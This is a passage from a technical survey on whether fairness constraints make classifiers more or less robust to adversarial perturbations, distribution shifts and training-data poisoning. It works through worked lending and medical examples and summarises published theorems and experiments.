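| Error among defaulters | 25.2% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| Error among good payers | 25.2% | 35.2% | 38.1% |
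| Natural error | 25.2% | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| Boundary error | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Robust error | 30.3% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| Fairness gap, clean inputs (points) | 0 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| Fairness gap, perturbed inputs (points) | 3.5 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Average distance to the cut-off | 1.45 | 1.53 | 1.57 |

The fair model does worst under attack, with a robust error 3.3 points above the unconstrained model's, so the title of the 2022 paper is correct for this population. But about 2.3 of those points, roughly two thirds, are natural error, which the fairness constraint adds even without an attack. Only about 1.1 points come from the extra people near the boundary.

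The fair model also loses more accuracy under attack, since its boundary error is about a quarter higher. But it keeps most of its fairness. When the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible, its fairness gap grows from zero to 3.5 points, while the unconstrained model's gap stays at about 24.

The last column illustrates an earlier result. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of population to show that training for robustness raises the error in the more spread-out class and lowers it in the other. Here, that training widens the gap between the classes from 24.4 points to 30.0. Tran and colleagues added the fair cut-off to the comparison and showed that it reduces robustness.

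A weaker fairness requirement has a smaller effect. Suppose the bank minimises the average error plus λ times half the difference between the two error rates. At λ = 0.2 the cut-off is −0.07 and the robust error is 28.2%, about midway between the unconstrained and fair models. The cut-off reaches −0.33 at λ = (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is one third in this case, and raising λ beyond that doesn't move it further.

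Training usually minimises a smoother loss instead of the error rate, which can make the problem worse. Many common losses grow without limit as a misclassified person gets further from the boundary, so a few good payers with very low scores can dominate their class's average loss and lower the fair cut-off even further. Tran and colleagues propose capping the loss at 1 for each person (the "ramp loss"), so that someone far on the wrong side of the boundary counts no more than any other clear mistake. The cap reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the conflict appears even in the table, where every mistake counts equally.

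### Why the fair cut-off is in the middle of the crowd

Tran and colleagues also proved that, of all cut-offs between the two means, the fair one has the smallest average distance to the data, and they treat this as the main reason for its fragility. If both classes have error rate e and are equally common, the model approves a share e of the defaulters and 1 − e of the good payers, which is half of all applicants. The fair cut-off is therefore the median score. The median minimises average distance in any population, so this part of the result holds even if the scores don't follow bell curves.

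But the average distance is only loosely related to boundary error. Suppose half the applicants score 20 and default, while the other half score 80 and repay. A cut-off of 50 has an average distance of 30, the smallest possible, yet an attacker who can change scores by 2 points can't flip any decisions. Boundary error depends only on how many correctly classified people are within ε of the cut-off. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) similarly cites a bound on robust error that equals the ordinary error plus a term for the volume around the boundary.

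The two measures agree in the bell-curve population, but Tran and colleagues had to prove the result for boundary error separately, under stricter conditions. One is that ε is at most a quarter of the distance between the means.

### When the groups are not the classes

The least realistic assumption is that the protected group and the label are the same. This makes some sense for an image classifier that should recognise cats as reliably as cars, and Tran and colleagues use the image classes as groups in some of their experiments. But a bank worries about groups such as women or ethnic minorities, each of which includes both people who repay their loans and people who default.

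Part of the theorem still holds after this change. The unconstrained and robust cut-offs stay in the same order, because they depend only on how scores relate to repayment. But the fair cut-off need not be at the median, because equal error rates in two mixed groups no longer imply that the bank approves half of all applicants. The group with more errors also need not be the one that gains from a lower cut-off. Fairness could therefore move the cut-off in either direction, including toward the robust cut-off.

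It's easy to build a population where that happens. Let two groups have 500 applicants each, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 default | 325 default |
| 49 | 50 default | none |
| 51 | 25 repay | none |
| 80 | 125 repay | 150 repay, 25 default |

The most accurate cut-off is 50. It classifies everybody in group A correctly and misclassifies only the 25 defaulters in group B who score 80, so the error rate is zero in group A and 5% in group B. If applicants can change their scores by 2 points, all 75 people in group A who score 49 or 51 can cross the cut-off.

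The bank can satisfy accuracy parity with the fewest added errors by moving the cut-off into the empty stretch between 51 and 80, say to 60. It then wrongly rejects the 25 good payers at 51, which makes the error rate 5% in both groups.

| | Cut-off 50 (unconstrained) | Cut-off 60 (fair) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 2.5% | 5% |
| Boundary error | 7.5% | 0% |
| Robust error | 10% | 5% |
| Average distance to the cut-off | 27.8 | 31.8 |

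Fairness halves the robust error in this case but doubles the natural error. No cut-off has a lower robust error than 60 does, so a bank that cared only about robustness could choose the same one. However, accuracy parity allows the bank to achieve equality in an unattractive way, by turning down 25 creditworthy people in group A without helping anyone in group B.

This population is as contrived as the bell curves, and shows only that Tran and colleagues' conclusion isn't a general law. For a real bank, the answer depends on whether the fairness requirement moves the cut-off into a more or less crowded part of the score range, which no one can prove without knowing the scores.

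### The other assumptions

The direction of the effect also depends on the balance between the classes. Changing how common each class is doesn't change the error rate within it at a given cut-off, so the fair cut-off in the bell-curve example stays at −0.33. But the unconstrained cut-off moves down as good payers become more common. When they outnumber defaulters by two to one, it also reaches −0.33, and the fairness requirement has no effect. With a larger majority of good payers, fairness would push the cut-off up. In general, the direction reverses when good payers outnumber defaulters by K to one.

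Accuracy parity is the only one of the four fairness measures from the first section that is much use when groups and classes coincide. Equal opportunity compares good payers across groups, and here they are all in one group. Demographic parity would require the bank to approve defaulters as often as good payers. In the example, a cut-off of −3 does this by approving 97.7% of both. The natural error is then 50%. The boundary error drops from 4.0% to 0.7%, but only because the cut-off is so low that the model approves almost everyone and hardly anyone has a score near it. (Tran and colleagues consider only cut-offs between the two means, so their theorem doesn't cover this one.) A fairness requirement can therefore raise or lower the boundary error for the same population, depending on the measure.

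The one-feature setting also covers Xu and colleagues' version, which has any number of features that all behave alike, because those features reduce to a single score. Small changes to many features add up to a large change in that score. With 100 independent features, class means of −0.1 and 0.1 on each, and standard deviations of 1 and 2, an attacker who can change every feature by 0.02 produces exactly the errors in the first table.

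When features differ, though, fairness can alter more than the cut-off. A linear model approves an applicant when w·x + b is positive, where w lists the weights on the features, and the distance to its boundary is

Δ(x, f) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

This assumes the attacker's changes are measured as straight-line distance. A fairness requirement may change the weights themselves, for instance by reducing the model's reliance on a stand-in for group membership. That can move the boundary closer to people or further from them, and a single-score model can't represent this movement.

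### Attacks on accuracy and attacks on fairness

Tran and colleagues studied attacks meant to make a model err, but an attacker might instead want it to discriminate. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025) proves that robustness to either kind of attack supports robustness to the other, which at first seems to contradict Tran and colleagues' conclusion. An earlier version, *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023), gives the argument in detail.

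The model in this argument gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. An attack on accuracy lowers the scores of good payers and raises those of defaulters. An attack on demographic parity ignores repayment: it raises every score in the advantaged group and lowers every score in the disadvantaged one. If group A is the advantaged group, the attacks push scores in these directions:

| | Attack on accuracy | Attack on demographic parity |
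|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | Down | Up |
| Group A, would default | Up | Up |
| Group B, would repay | Down | Down |
| Group B, would default | Up | Down |

The two attacks are the same for group A's defaulters and group B's good payers, who make up 480 of the 1,000 applicants in the bank's original table. If a model's scores for these people barely move under one attack, they also barely move under the other.

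The remaining 520 people need an extra step, which relies on the model being smooth. Take a good payer in group A and a similar one in group B, and let the attacker change their files in T small steps of size s. If the files have m features, and M limits how quickly the slope of the scoring function can change, then under an attack on accuracy

change in A's score ≤ change in B's score + √m · s · M · (d₁ + … + d_T)

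where d₁ to d_T are the distances between the two applicants at each step. Suppose the bank has trained its model to resist attacks on fairness. Group B's good payers are then hard to push down, and the inequality extends some of that protection to similar people in group A when the attack is on accuracy. A companion theorem works in the other direction. It limits how differently an attack on fairness can affect similar good payers in the two groups, so training against attacks on accuracy also helps to stabilise the fairness gap.

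The strength of this guarantee depends on the last term. With one feature, ten steps of 0.02, M = 0.1 and two applicants who stay 0.5 apart, the term adds 1 percentage point. With 100 features and everything else unchanged, it adds 10 points, which may be larger than the effect of the attack itself. The term is also large if the model has sharp bends or if the groups have few similar members.

The proof has two other weaknesses. It approximates each step of the attack by a straight line, and it compares upper limits on how far scores can move rather than the actual movements. Adversarial training reduces the upper limit for group A, provided that it doesn't increase M or the distances, but that doesn't guarantee that the group's scores will move less.

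The 2023 version also relates attacks on different fairness measures. If an attacker gets the model to approve everyone in group A and reject everyone in group B, the demographic parity gap and both equalized odds differences are as large as possible. But an attack can maximize both equalized odds differences without maximizing the demographic parity gap. If the attacker makes the model wrong about everyone in group A and right about everyone in group B, both equalized odds differences are 100 points. The bank then approves 50% of group A (all defaulters) and 40% of group B (all good payers), so the demographic parity gap is 10 points.

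None of this contradicts Tran and colleagues, because Chai and colleagues' theorem relates two kinds of stability and does not address how fair the model was before the attack. A model can satisfy the theorem with a large fairness gap that no attacker can change much.

The bell-curve example is consistent with both results. An attacker can widen the gap in error rates by pushing every score in the same direction. Pushing scores down, for instance, hurts good payers and helps defaulters. With changes of up to 0.2, the most damaging push adds 9.9 points to the fair model's gap, 7.0 to the unconstrained model's and 6.5 to the robust model's. Boundary errors follow the same order, at 5.0%, 4.0% and 3.7%, so the robust model best resists attacks on both accuracy and fairness. But it is also the least fair of the three. Its gap grows from 30 points to about 36, while the fair model's gap is still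 under 10 points after the attack.

Chai and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply that closing the gap on clean data will make a bank's model harder to attack. Chai and colleagues warn that a model that appears fair in everyday use may treat groups quite differently after subtle changes to the inputs. A bank that wants a small gap that stays small under attack has to require both fairness and stability. This may be feasible when groups and labels differ. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) reports useful combinations of demographic parity and robustness in income data where the group is sex.

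## Proofs about changes in the population

When a bank expands into a new region, its applicants change, but nobody has chosen them to damage its model. Proofs about this kind of change therefore don't have to assume the worst case. Some show that a fairness constraint makes the model more accurate after the expansion, and others show that it makes the model less accurate. The result depends on which constraint the bank uses and what has changed.

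### When the group proportions change

*Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) describes each model by its risk profile, the list of its average losses in each group. A model that gets 10% of group A and 30% of group B wrong has the risk profile (10%, 30%). Its overall error is the average of those two numbers, weighted by each group's share of the population. A subpopulation shift changes the weights but not the risk profile.

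Suppose the bank's unconstrained model has this profile, and the best model that satisfies risk parity gets 18% wrong in both groups. If group A makes up a share s of the applicants in the new region, the overall errors are:

unconstrained: 10% · s + 30% · (1 − s)

fair: 18%

The two are equal when s is 60%. In general, if the unconstrained model has risks R_A and R_B, with R_B the larger, and the fair model has risk R_fair in both groups, the fairness constraint makes the bank's model less accurate in the new region (or at best no more accurate) when

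s ≥ (R_B − R_fair) / (R_B − R_A)

and more accurate when s is smaller.

| Group A's share in the new region | Unconstrained model's error | Fair model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 18% |
| 60% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 18% |

Group A's share of the training data can't be below the threshold, because the unconstrained model has the lowest error on that data by definition. A small shift may therefore not be enough to give the fair model the lower error. If the bank trained on data with 80% of applicants in group A, group B's share would have to more than double, from 20% to over 40%, before the fair model did better.

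The fair model is more robust in one sense, because its error stays at 18% whatever the mix of groups. The unconstrained model's accuracy drops by 6 percentage points when group A's share falls from 80% to 50%. The fair model also has higher worst-group accuracy, at 82% against 70%. But if the bank stays in a region like its old one, its error rate is 4 percentage points higher with the fair model than with the unconstrained one.

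The threshold also depends on how the fair model achieves equality. If the bank could reach risk parity only by raising group A's error to 30%, the threshold would be zero and the constraint wouldn't improve accuracy for any mix of applicants. The bank in the earlier example, which turned down 25 creditworthy people in group A without helping anyone in group B, was in this position.

### Recovering the best model for the new region

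Besides improving a bank's model, the fairness constraint might lead the bank to the model it would have chosen if it had trained on data from the new region. Maity and colleagues determine whether it does, assuming that the best model for the new region is fair. If that model is unfair, no fairness constraint can recover it.

With risk parity, the answer is then always yes. A fair model has the same loss in both groups, so its overall loss is the same whatever the mix. The fair model that does best on the old data is therefore also the best fair model in the new region, and by assumption no other model does better there. This holds no matter how few members of group B are in the training data, as long as the bank has enough data to measure each group's loss accurately.

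Maity and colleagues also consider conditional risk parity, which requires people with the same label to have the same average loss in every group. If the loss is the error rate, this is equalized odds. A fair model then has one average loss for good payers and another for defaulters, whatever their group, so its overall loss depends only on the share of applicants who repay. The constraint therefore recovers the best model if that share is the same in both populations, even if the mix of groups among good payers and among defaulters changes completely.

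That condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the exact condition, let w be the list of the categories' shares in the training data, R a model's risk profile, and R* the profile of the best model for the new region. The constraint recovers R* if and only if there is some adjustment a to the shares such that

a · R = 0 for every fair profile R, and R* minimises (w + a) · R over all available profiles

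The first part means that the adjustment makes no difference to the comparison between fair models. The second means that, with the adjusted shares, even an unconstrained bank would choose R*. Maity and colleagues express this geometrically, by splitting the difference between the two populations into a part perpendicular to the fair profiles and a remainder. The constraint cancels the perpendicular part, however large it is. The remainder has to be small enough that R* would have survived it anyway. (The proof also requires that the bank be able to choose at random between models.)

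If the remainder is too large, fairness can do harm even though the ideal model is fair. Maity and colleagues show this with a drawing of three models as the corners of a triangle, and it is easy to supply numbers. Suppose the training data consist of 10% good payers and 10% defaulters from group A, and 5% good payers and 75% defaulters from group B. In the new region each category makes up 25%. The bank can choose among three models:

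| | Balanced | Strict | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: good payers rejected | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Group A: defaulters approved | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Group B: good payers rejected | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Group B: defaulters approved | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Error on the training data | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Error in the new region | 10% | 20% | 15% |

An unconstrained bank picks the mixed model. A bank that requires equalized odds has to choose between the balanced and strict models, and it picks the strict one because it looks better on the training data. In the new region, the bank's error is 20% with the requirement and 15% without it, even though the best model there satisfies equalized odds perfectly. This happens because the share of good payers rose from 15% to 50%, a change that equalized odds does not protect against.

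Maity and colleagues tested their theory with logistic regression and an equalized odds constraint. In simulated data, they varied the smaller group's share of the training data from 2% to 50% and tested on groups of equal size. The constrained model's accuracy barely changed. With only 2% of the data from the smaller group, the unconstrained model misclassified one of the four categories entirely, so its accuracy was close to 75%.

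They also used two standard datasets. One contains records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), and the task is to predict who will reoffend. The other (Adult) contains census records, and the task is to predict income. For the shifted test, they resampled the test data so that all the groups were equally common but the share of each label stayed the same. The accuracies, averaged over 100 runs, were:

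| | Test data like the training data | Test data with equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, unconstrained | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| COMPAS, constrained | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Adult, unconstrained | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Adult, constrained | 84.3% | 85.2% |

On COMPAS, the constraint lowered performance by 0.8 points without a shift and raised it by 1.8 points with one. On Adult, the gain was 0.4 points, no larger than the uncertainty Maity and colleagues report. They built both tests to meet the condition in their theorem, so the results don't show how often real shifts meet it. The unconstrained model was also trained on the wrong mix of groups, and Asiaee and Aryan warn in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) that a fairness constraint can look helpful merely because it corrects such a mix.

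### When records are missing or mislabelled

Even if the bank stays in the same region, its training data may misrepresent that region. Perhaps a branch lost the files of many group B customers who repaid, or loan officers recorded some of them as defaulters. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that an equal opportunity constraint can completely undo this kind of damage.

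In their deliberately simple setting, the best possible classifier for each group separates applicants with good files from those with poor files, and the same share of each group has good files. People with good files usually repay and people with poor files usually default, but each person is an exception with probability η, which is below one half and the same in both groups. The two groups therefore repay at equal rates.

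The records for group A are accurate. In group B, a good payer's record stays in the data with probability β₊, and a defaulter's with probability β₋. Each remaining good payer is then recorded as a defaulter with probability ν.

Suppose the bank has 3,600 applicants in group A and 1,200 in group B, half of each group have good files, and η is one third. The bank has lost three quarters of the records of good payers in group B and nothing else:

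| Group B | Repay | Default | Repay, in the data | Default, in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good file | 400 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Poor file | 200 | 400 | 50 | 400 |

In the data, most members of group B with good files default, so an unconstrained model rejects the whole group. That is the right decision for only half of the group, while the best classifier would decide correctly for two thirds of it.

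Equal opportunity prevents this mistake. If the bank accepts none of group B's good payers, it must accept none of group A's either. Rejecting group B's good files removes 100 apparent errors, since 200 of those people seem to default and 100 seem to repay. But rejecting group A's good files adds 600 errors, because 1,200 of those people repay and 600 default. The bank therefore makes fewer apparent errors by approving good files in both groups, which is what the best classifier does.

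The best classifier also passes the fairness test on the damaged data, accepting two thirds of the recorded good payers in each group (100 of 150 in group B and 1,200 of 1,800 in group A). The bank lost records at random, so the remaining good payers are fewer but still typical. The fake good payers that the attacker hid among group B's defaulters were not typical. Equal opportunity can therefore repair the damage from randomly lost records but magnify the harm from fake ones like these.

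Blum and Stangl's theorem states exactly how much bias the constraint can handle. If r is group B's share of the population, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is the best classifier for the true population when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality ensures that the best classifier looks better than rejecting everybody, and the second that it looks better than approving everybody. The accurate data from group A must outweigh the biased data from group B. Both inequalities hold for any amount of this kind of bias if group B is at most a third of the population and η is below one quarter, or if group B is at most a quarter and η is below one third.

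When the first condition fails, the constraint extends the harm to the other group. Suppose the groups are equal in size, half of each have good files, η is 0.4, and only a fifth of group B's good payers remain in the data. The best classifier has a true error of 40%. An unconstrained bank rejects all of group B but still applies the best classifier to group A, for an error of 45%. With an equal opportunity constraint, the bank rejects everybody, and its error rises to 50%.

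Other interventions recover the best classifier less often:

| Intervention | Records missing | Good payers mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions above | Yes, under the conditions above | Yes, under the conditions above |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under similar conditions | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

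Equalized odds fails with mislabelled data because the best classifier approves many good payers whom the bank has recorded as defaulters. These approvals count as false positives, and only group B has them. Demographic parity fails as soon as good payers are missing from the data. In the example, the best classifier approves half of group A but only 300 of the 750 people in group B's records, or 40%.

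Reweighting gives group B's recorded good payers extra weight until their share of the group matches the share in group A. If the bank has both mislabelled good payers and lost the records of defaulters, the shares may already match by accident, so reweighting changes nothing.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also relaxed the simple setting by allowing the probability of an exception to vary between applicants, as long as it never exceeds η and the groups still repay at equal rates.

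They then dropped the division into good and poor files. The constraint still recovers the best available classifier if that classifier satisfies equal opportunity and would remain the best after any small distortion of the repayment probabilities. The bank can lose most of its group B records, but it must lose good payers and defaulters at nearly the same rate. With a tolerance of 5%, if a fifth of group B's defaulters remain in the data, then between 19% and 21% of its good payers must remain too.

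All of these results assume that the two groups' true repayment rates are equal. In the bank's original table, half of group A and 40% of group B would repay, so none of the theorems would apply.

### When the link between group and label changes

A model can also fail because it has learned a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, use the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. If most of the women in the training data have pneumonia and most of the men don't, the model can do well by recognising a patient's sex from the image. A model that relies on sex in this way will make errors in a hospital where the pattern is reversed.

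The setting is "anti-causal" because the label causes the features. Pneumonia changes the X-ray, and so does the patient's sex. Makar and D'Amour assume that pneumonia and sex are correlated but that neither causes the other. A woman with pneumonia therefore produces the same kind of image at a new hospital, even if the correlation there is different.

The fairness measure is separation, which requires the model's prediction to be independent of the group once the label is known. It is a strict form of equalized odds that applies to the whole distribution of scores. The protection it gives follows in a few lines. Let R(s, y) be the model's average loss for patients of sex s with label y. These four numbers are the same in every hospital, because the images for each kind of patient are the same. If P is the share of each label and P′ describes the new hospital, the overall loss there is

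R′ = Σ over y of P(Y = y) · [P′(woman | Y = y) · R(woman, y) + P′(man | Y = y) · R(man, y)]

Under separation, R(woman, y) and R(man, y) are equal, so call them both R(y). The shares of women and men with a given label add up to one, which leaves

R′ = Σ over y of P(Y = y) · R(y)

The model's loss no longer depends on the correlation between sex and pneumonia, so it is the same in every hospital with the same overall rate of pneumonia.

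Suppose a model that uses sex as a shortcut misclassifies 5% of patients who fit the old pattern (women with pneumonia and men without it) and 40% of the rest. A second model satisfies separation and misclassifies 15% of the patients in each set.

| Patients who fit the pattern | Patients who don't | Shortcut model's error | Separation model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 8.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 90% | 36.5% | 15% |

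The shortcut model is better in any hospital where at least 71% of patients fit the pattern, including the original one, and the separation model is better in the rest. The shortcut model's equalized odds gap is 35 points in both hospitals, so its unfairness was detectable before the shift and was an early sign of the later loss of accuracy.

Separation guarantees that the loss is steady, but the loss could still be high. Makar and D'Amour therefore also assume that the part of the image affected by pneumonia can be isolated from the part affected by sex. They then prove that the best model among those with a steady loss uses only the pneumonia part and satisfies separation. A hospital group that cares about performance everywhere would therefore choose separation even if it had no interest in fairness.

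Demographic parity has the opposite effect in this setting. If women have pneumonia more often than men in the training data, a model that uses only the signs of pneumonia will flag women more often. To equalise the rates, the model has to compensate for sex, so its accuracy again depends on the correlation between sex and pneumonia.

Makar and D'Amour tested these predictions in 2022 on 21,232 X-ray studies from a public dataset. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They tested the models on six sets in which this figure ranged from 10% to 95%. An ordinary neural network did best on data like its training data, but its performance dropped quickly as the correlation between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed. A network with a demographic parity penalty learned to use sex in the opposite direction.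 Models with smaller equalized odds gaps had steadier losses across the test sets.

The method used to enforce separation made a large difference. One network was trained with a direct penalty on differences between women and men with the same label. It still relied on sex to some extent, because training split each batch of 64 images by label and sex, which left few images for each comparison. Another network was trained on data reweighted so that sex and pneumonia were uncorrelated, with a penalty on any remaining difference between the sexes. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on data similar to the training data, but did better on the test sets that differed most from it. It also came closer to separation than the network with the direct penalty.

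The argument depends on the direction of causation. Makar and D'Amour contrast pneumonia with predicting heart disease from environmental risks, where the features help to cause the label. Loan applications resemble the second case, since an applicant's income and debts partly determine whether the loan gets repaid. We then have less reason to expect good payers in a new region to have files like those of good payers in the old one, and the four losses in the formula may change. In some settings of this kind, demographic parity is compatible with the most robust model, so the advice can reverse. How the label appears in the features can also differ by group. For example, children and adults with the same heart condition have very different electrocardiograms. Separation still keeps the loss steady in that case, but the best model with a steady loss is no longer the one described above. Working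 out which causal structure applies to a real clinical failure is a separate problem.

### How far a fairness gap can grow

The results so far mostly concern accuracy. A bank may also want to know whether a gap between groups that is small today will stay small. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, take a fixed model, assume a limit on the size of the shift, and calculate the largest gap that could result.

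First consider a change in the labels, such as a recession, in which good payers and defaulters keep the same kinds of files but become more or less common. As in the earlier example of a changed repayment rate, this leaves the equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps alone but can move the demographic parity gap. If the share of good payers in group g moves by at most B_g, then with two groups

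new gap ≤ old gap + B_A · |TPR_A − FPR_A| + B_B · |TPR_B − FPR_B|

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate.

In the bank's original model, these two rates are 60 points apart in group A and 65 points apart in group B, and the demographic parity gap is 19 points. If the share of good payers can move by 10 points in each group, the gap can reach 19 + 6 + 6.5 = 31.5 points. This happens if the share rises from 50% to 60% in group A and falls from 40% to 30% in group B. If the share falls by 10 points in both groups, as it might in a recession, the gap is only 19.5 points.

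The bound is looser for a model that better separates good payers from defaulters. A perfect classifier approves every good payer and no defaulters, a difference of 100 points, so its approval rate changes by as much as the repayment rate. A model that approves at random has a difference of zero, so it keeps demographic parity however repayment rates change. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and how well fairness transfers.

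Now suppose that the files change, but people with identical files still repay at identical rates. For each file x in group g, let ω_g(x) be how common it is in the new region divided by how common it was in the old one. If β_g is the group's old approval rate, then

new gap ≤ old gap + √(β_A(1 − β_A) · Var[ω_A]) + √(β_B(1 − β_B) · Var[ω_B])

The gap here is again the demographic parity gap. The square roots appear because the change in a group's approval rate equals the covariance between ω and the model's decision, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations.

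If half of each group's files become 20% more common and the other half 20% less common, the standard deviation of ω is 0.2. The bank approves 55% of group A and 36% of group B, so the extra terms are 9.9 and 9.6 points and the gap could be as large as 38.5 points. The extra term is largest for groups with approval rates near 50%. The actual gap would usually be much smaller, because it reaches the bound only if the shift makes approved files more common in group A and rejected files more common in group B.

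Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with changes in US census data. The bound for changing labels held for shifts over time and had the right order of magnitude. The bound for changing files, which they applied to shifts between states, was informative only for some choices of cut-off.

A newer bound connects this kind of shift to the crowding around the cut-off. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, let every applicant's file move by up to a distance δ, while groups and labels stay fixed and the model doesn't use group membership. For demographic parity,

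new gap ≤ old gap + (share of applicants within δ of the decision boundary) / (smaller group's share)

If 3% of applicants are that close to the boundary, the gap can grow by at most 15 points when the smaller group has 20% of applicants, and by at most 60 points when it has 5%. For equal opportunity, the denominator is the number of good payers in whichever group has fewer of them, as a share of the whole population. That share was 8% in the bank's table, so the gap can grow by at most 37.5 points.

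Ehyaei and colleagues also consider shifts in which only the average distance applicants move is limited, so a few can move a long way. If nobody starts near the boundary, the largest possible increase in the gap is at most proportional to this average distance. If some applicants start right at the boundary, the largest possible increase grows with the square root of the average distance, so a shift a hundred times smaller reduces it only about tenfold.

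These bounds apply to any model, whether or not the bank trained it to be fair. A fair model starts with a smaller gap, but the terms added to that gap depend on approval rates, error rates and how many applicants score near the cut-off. A fairness intervention may improve or worsen any of them.

### Which shifts favour fairness constraints

A fairness constraint that equalises a model's loss across categories protects the model against changes in the proportions of those categories. Risk parity equalises loss between groups, so a change in the size of the groups can't affect the overall loss. Separation equalises loss between groups within each label, so it also protects against a change in the link between group and label. Fairness does produce robustness here, but only if the bank chooses a fairness measure that matches the shift.

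| What changes | Effect of a fairness constraint |
|---|---|
| The group with more errors becomes more common | Risk parity keeps the error constant and gives a more accurate model once the shift is large enough |
| The group with fewer errors becomes more common | Risk parity keeps the error constant but gives a less accurate model |
| The link between group and label | Separation keeps the loss constant if the overall share of each label stays the same; demographic parity can make the model more fragile |
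| Good payers in one group go missing or get the wrong label, at random | Equal opportunity can recover the best model if the accurate data outweigh the biased data |
| The overall share of good payers | The equalized odds gap stays the same, but the constraint may select the wrong model |
| The files of good payers and defaulters | No general protection for accuracy or for the fairness gap |

The last row is the least favourable for fairness constraints. It is probably also the most common in practice, because applicants in a new region nearly always differ from the old ones in more than their group and whether they repay. A constraint might still help here, for example if it stops the model from relying on a stand-in for group membership that means something else in the new region. But it might equally push the model towards features that are even less stable, and the bank can't use any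 of these theorems to predict which will happen.

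## Experiments that poison the training data

In experiments on real datasets, fair models do clearly worse than unconstrained ones when the fairness constraint is equalized odds and the attacker exploits a small group. Results for cruder attacks are mixed.

### An attack on equalized odds

Chang and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2020. They used logistic regression on two datasets, COMPAS, with race as the group, and Adult, with gender as the group, and compared four models. The first was unconstrained. The second and third were trained to satisfy equalized odds, with an allowed gap on the training data of 10 points for one and 1 point for the other. The fourth was an unconstrained model with some of its decisions randomly changed to make the gap on the training data exactly zero.

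The attacker chooses poisoning records one at a time from a pool of real records. At each step, it picks the record with the highest weighted sum of the model's loss and fairness gap, then updates its own copy of the model. It can flip labels in adversarial labelling but not in adversarial sampling. When the fairness gap has zero weight, this is an older attack designed for unconstrained models, which Chang and colleagues used against their unconstrained model. They repeated each experiment 100 times on COMPAS and 50 times on Adult, with a new random split each time.

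When the attacker added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, the strongest attack on each model reduced test accuracy to these levels:

| | Unconstrained | Gap of at most 10 points | Gap of at most 1 point | Gap of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no attack | 93.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| COMPAS, sampling | 87.6% | 80.6% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| COMPAS, labelling | 84.8% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 68.3% |
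| Adult, no attack | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| Adult, sampling | 94.0% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| Adult, labelling | 89.3% | 85.5% | 80.9% | 81.1% |

The fair models lost more accuracy under attack than the unconstrained model and ended up less accurate. On COMPAS, the sampling attack lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for the unconstrained model and 20.4 points for the model with a 1-point tolerance. The exactly fair model ended up lowest but lost less (16.6 points), because it was already 6 points behind before the attack. Always predicting the more common label would be right about 61% of the time on COMPAS and 81% on Adult. On Adult, the labelling attack left the two strictest models no more accurate than that.

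The comparison slightly favors the unconstrained model, because it was tested against only one version of the attack and each fair model was tested against three. But the fair models also lost more when all four models were tested against the older sampling attack on COMPAS. They lost between 12.5 and 16.6 points, while the unconstrained model lost 6.1.

### Why the poison goes into the smallest category

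Chang and colleagues found that their most effective attack on COMPAS mostly chose members of the smaller group with the positive label, the rarest combination in the data. Only about 150 of the 2,111 clean training records are in this category, and the attacker adds 211 records. If all 211 were in this category, a model that classified every genuine record correctly and every poisoned record wrongly would appear to identify only 42% of the smaller group's positives, compared with 100% of the larger group's.

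As in the proof about equal opportunity, a model can close this apparent gap by fitting the poisoned records or by making more mistakes on the larger group, and the fair models did some of both. The model with a 1-point tolerance predicted the attacker's labels for about 20% of the poisoned records, and for nearly 40% when the attacker doubled the amount of poison. The unconstrained model predicted almost none of those labels, so it effectively ignored the poison. The larger group lost the most accuracy in the fair models, while the smaller group lost the most in the unconstrained one.

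### What happened to fairness

The attacks also undid the fairness intervention. On COMPAS, the strongest sampling attack raised the fairness gap on clean test data from 7 points to 53 for the model that satisfied equalized odds exactly on its training data, and from 21 points to 26 for the unconstrained model. After the attack, the constrained model was about twice as unfair as the unconstrained one.

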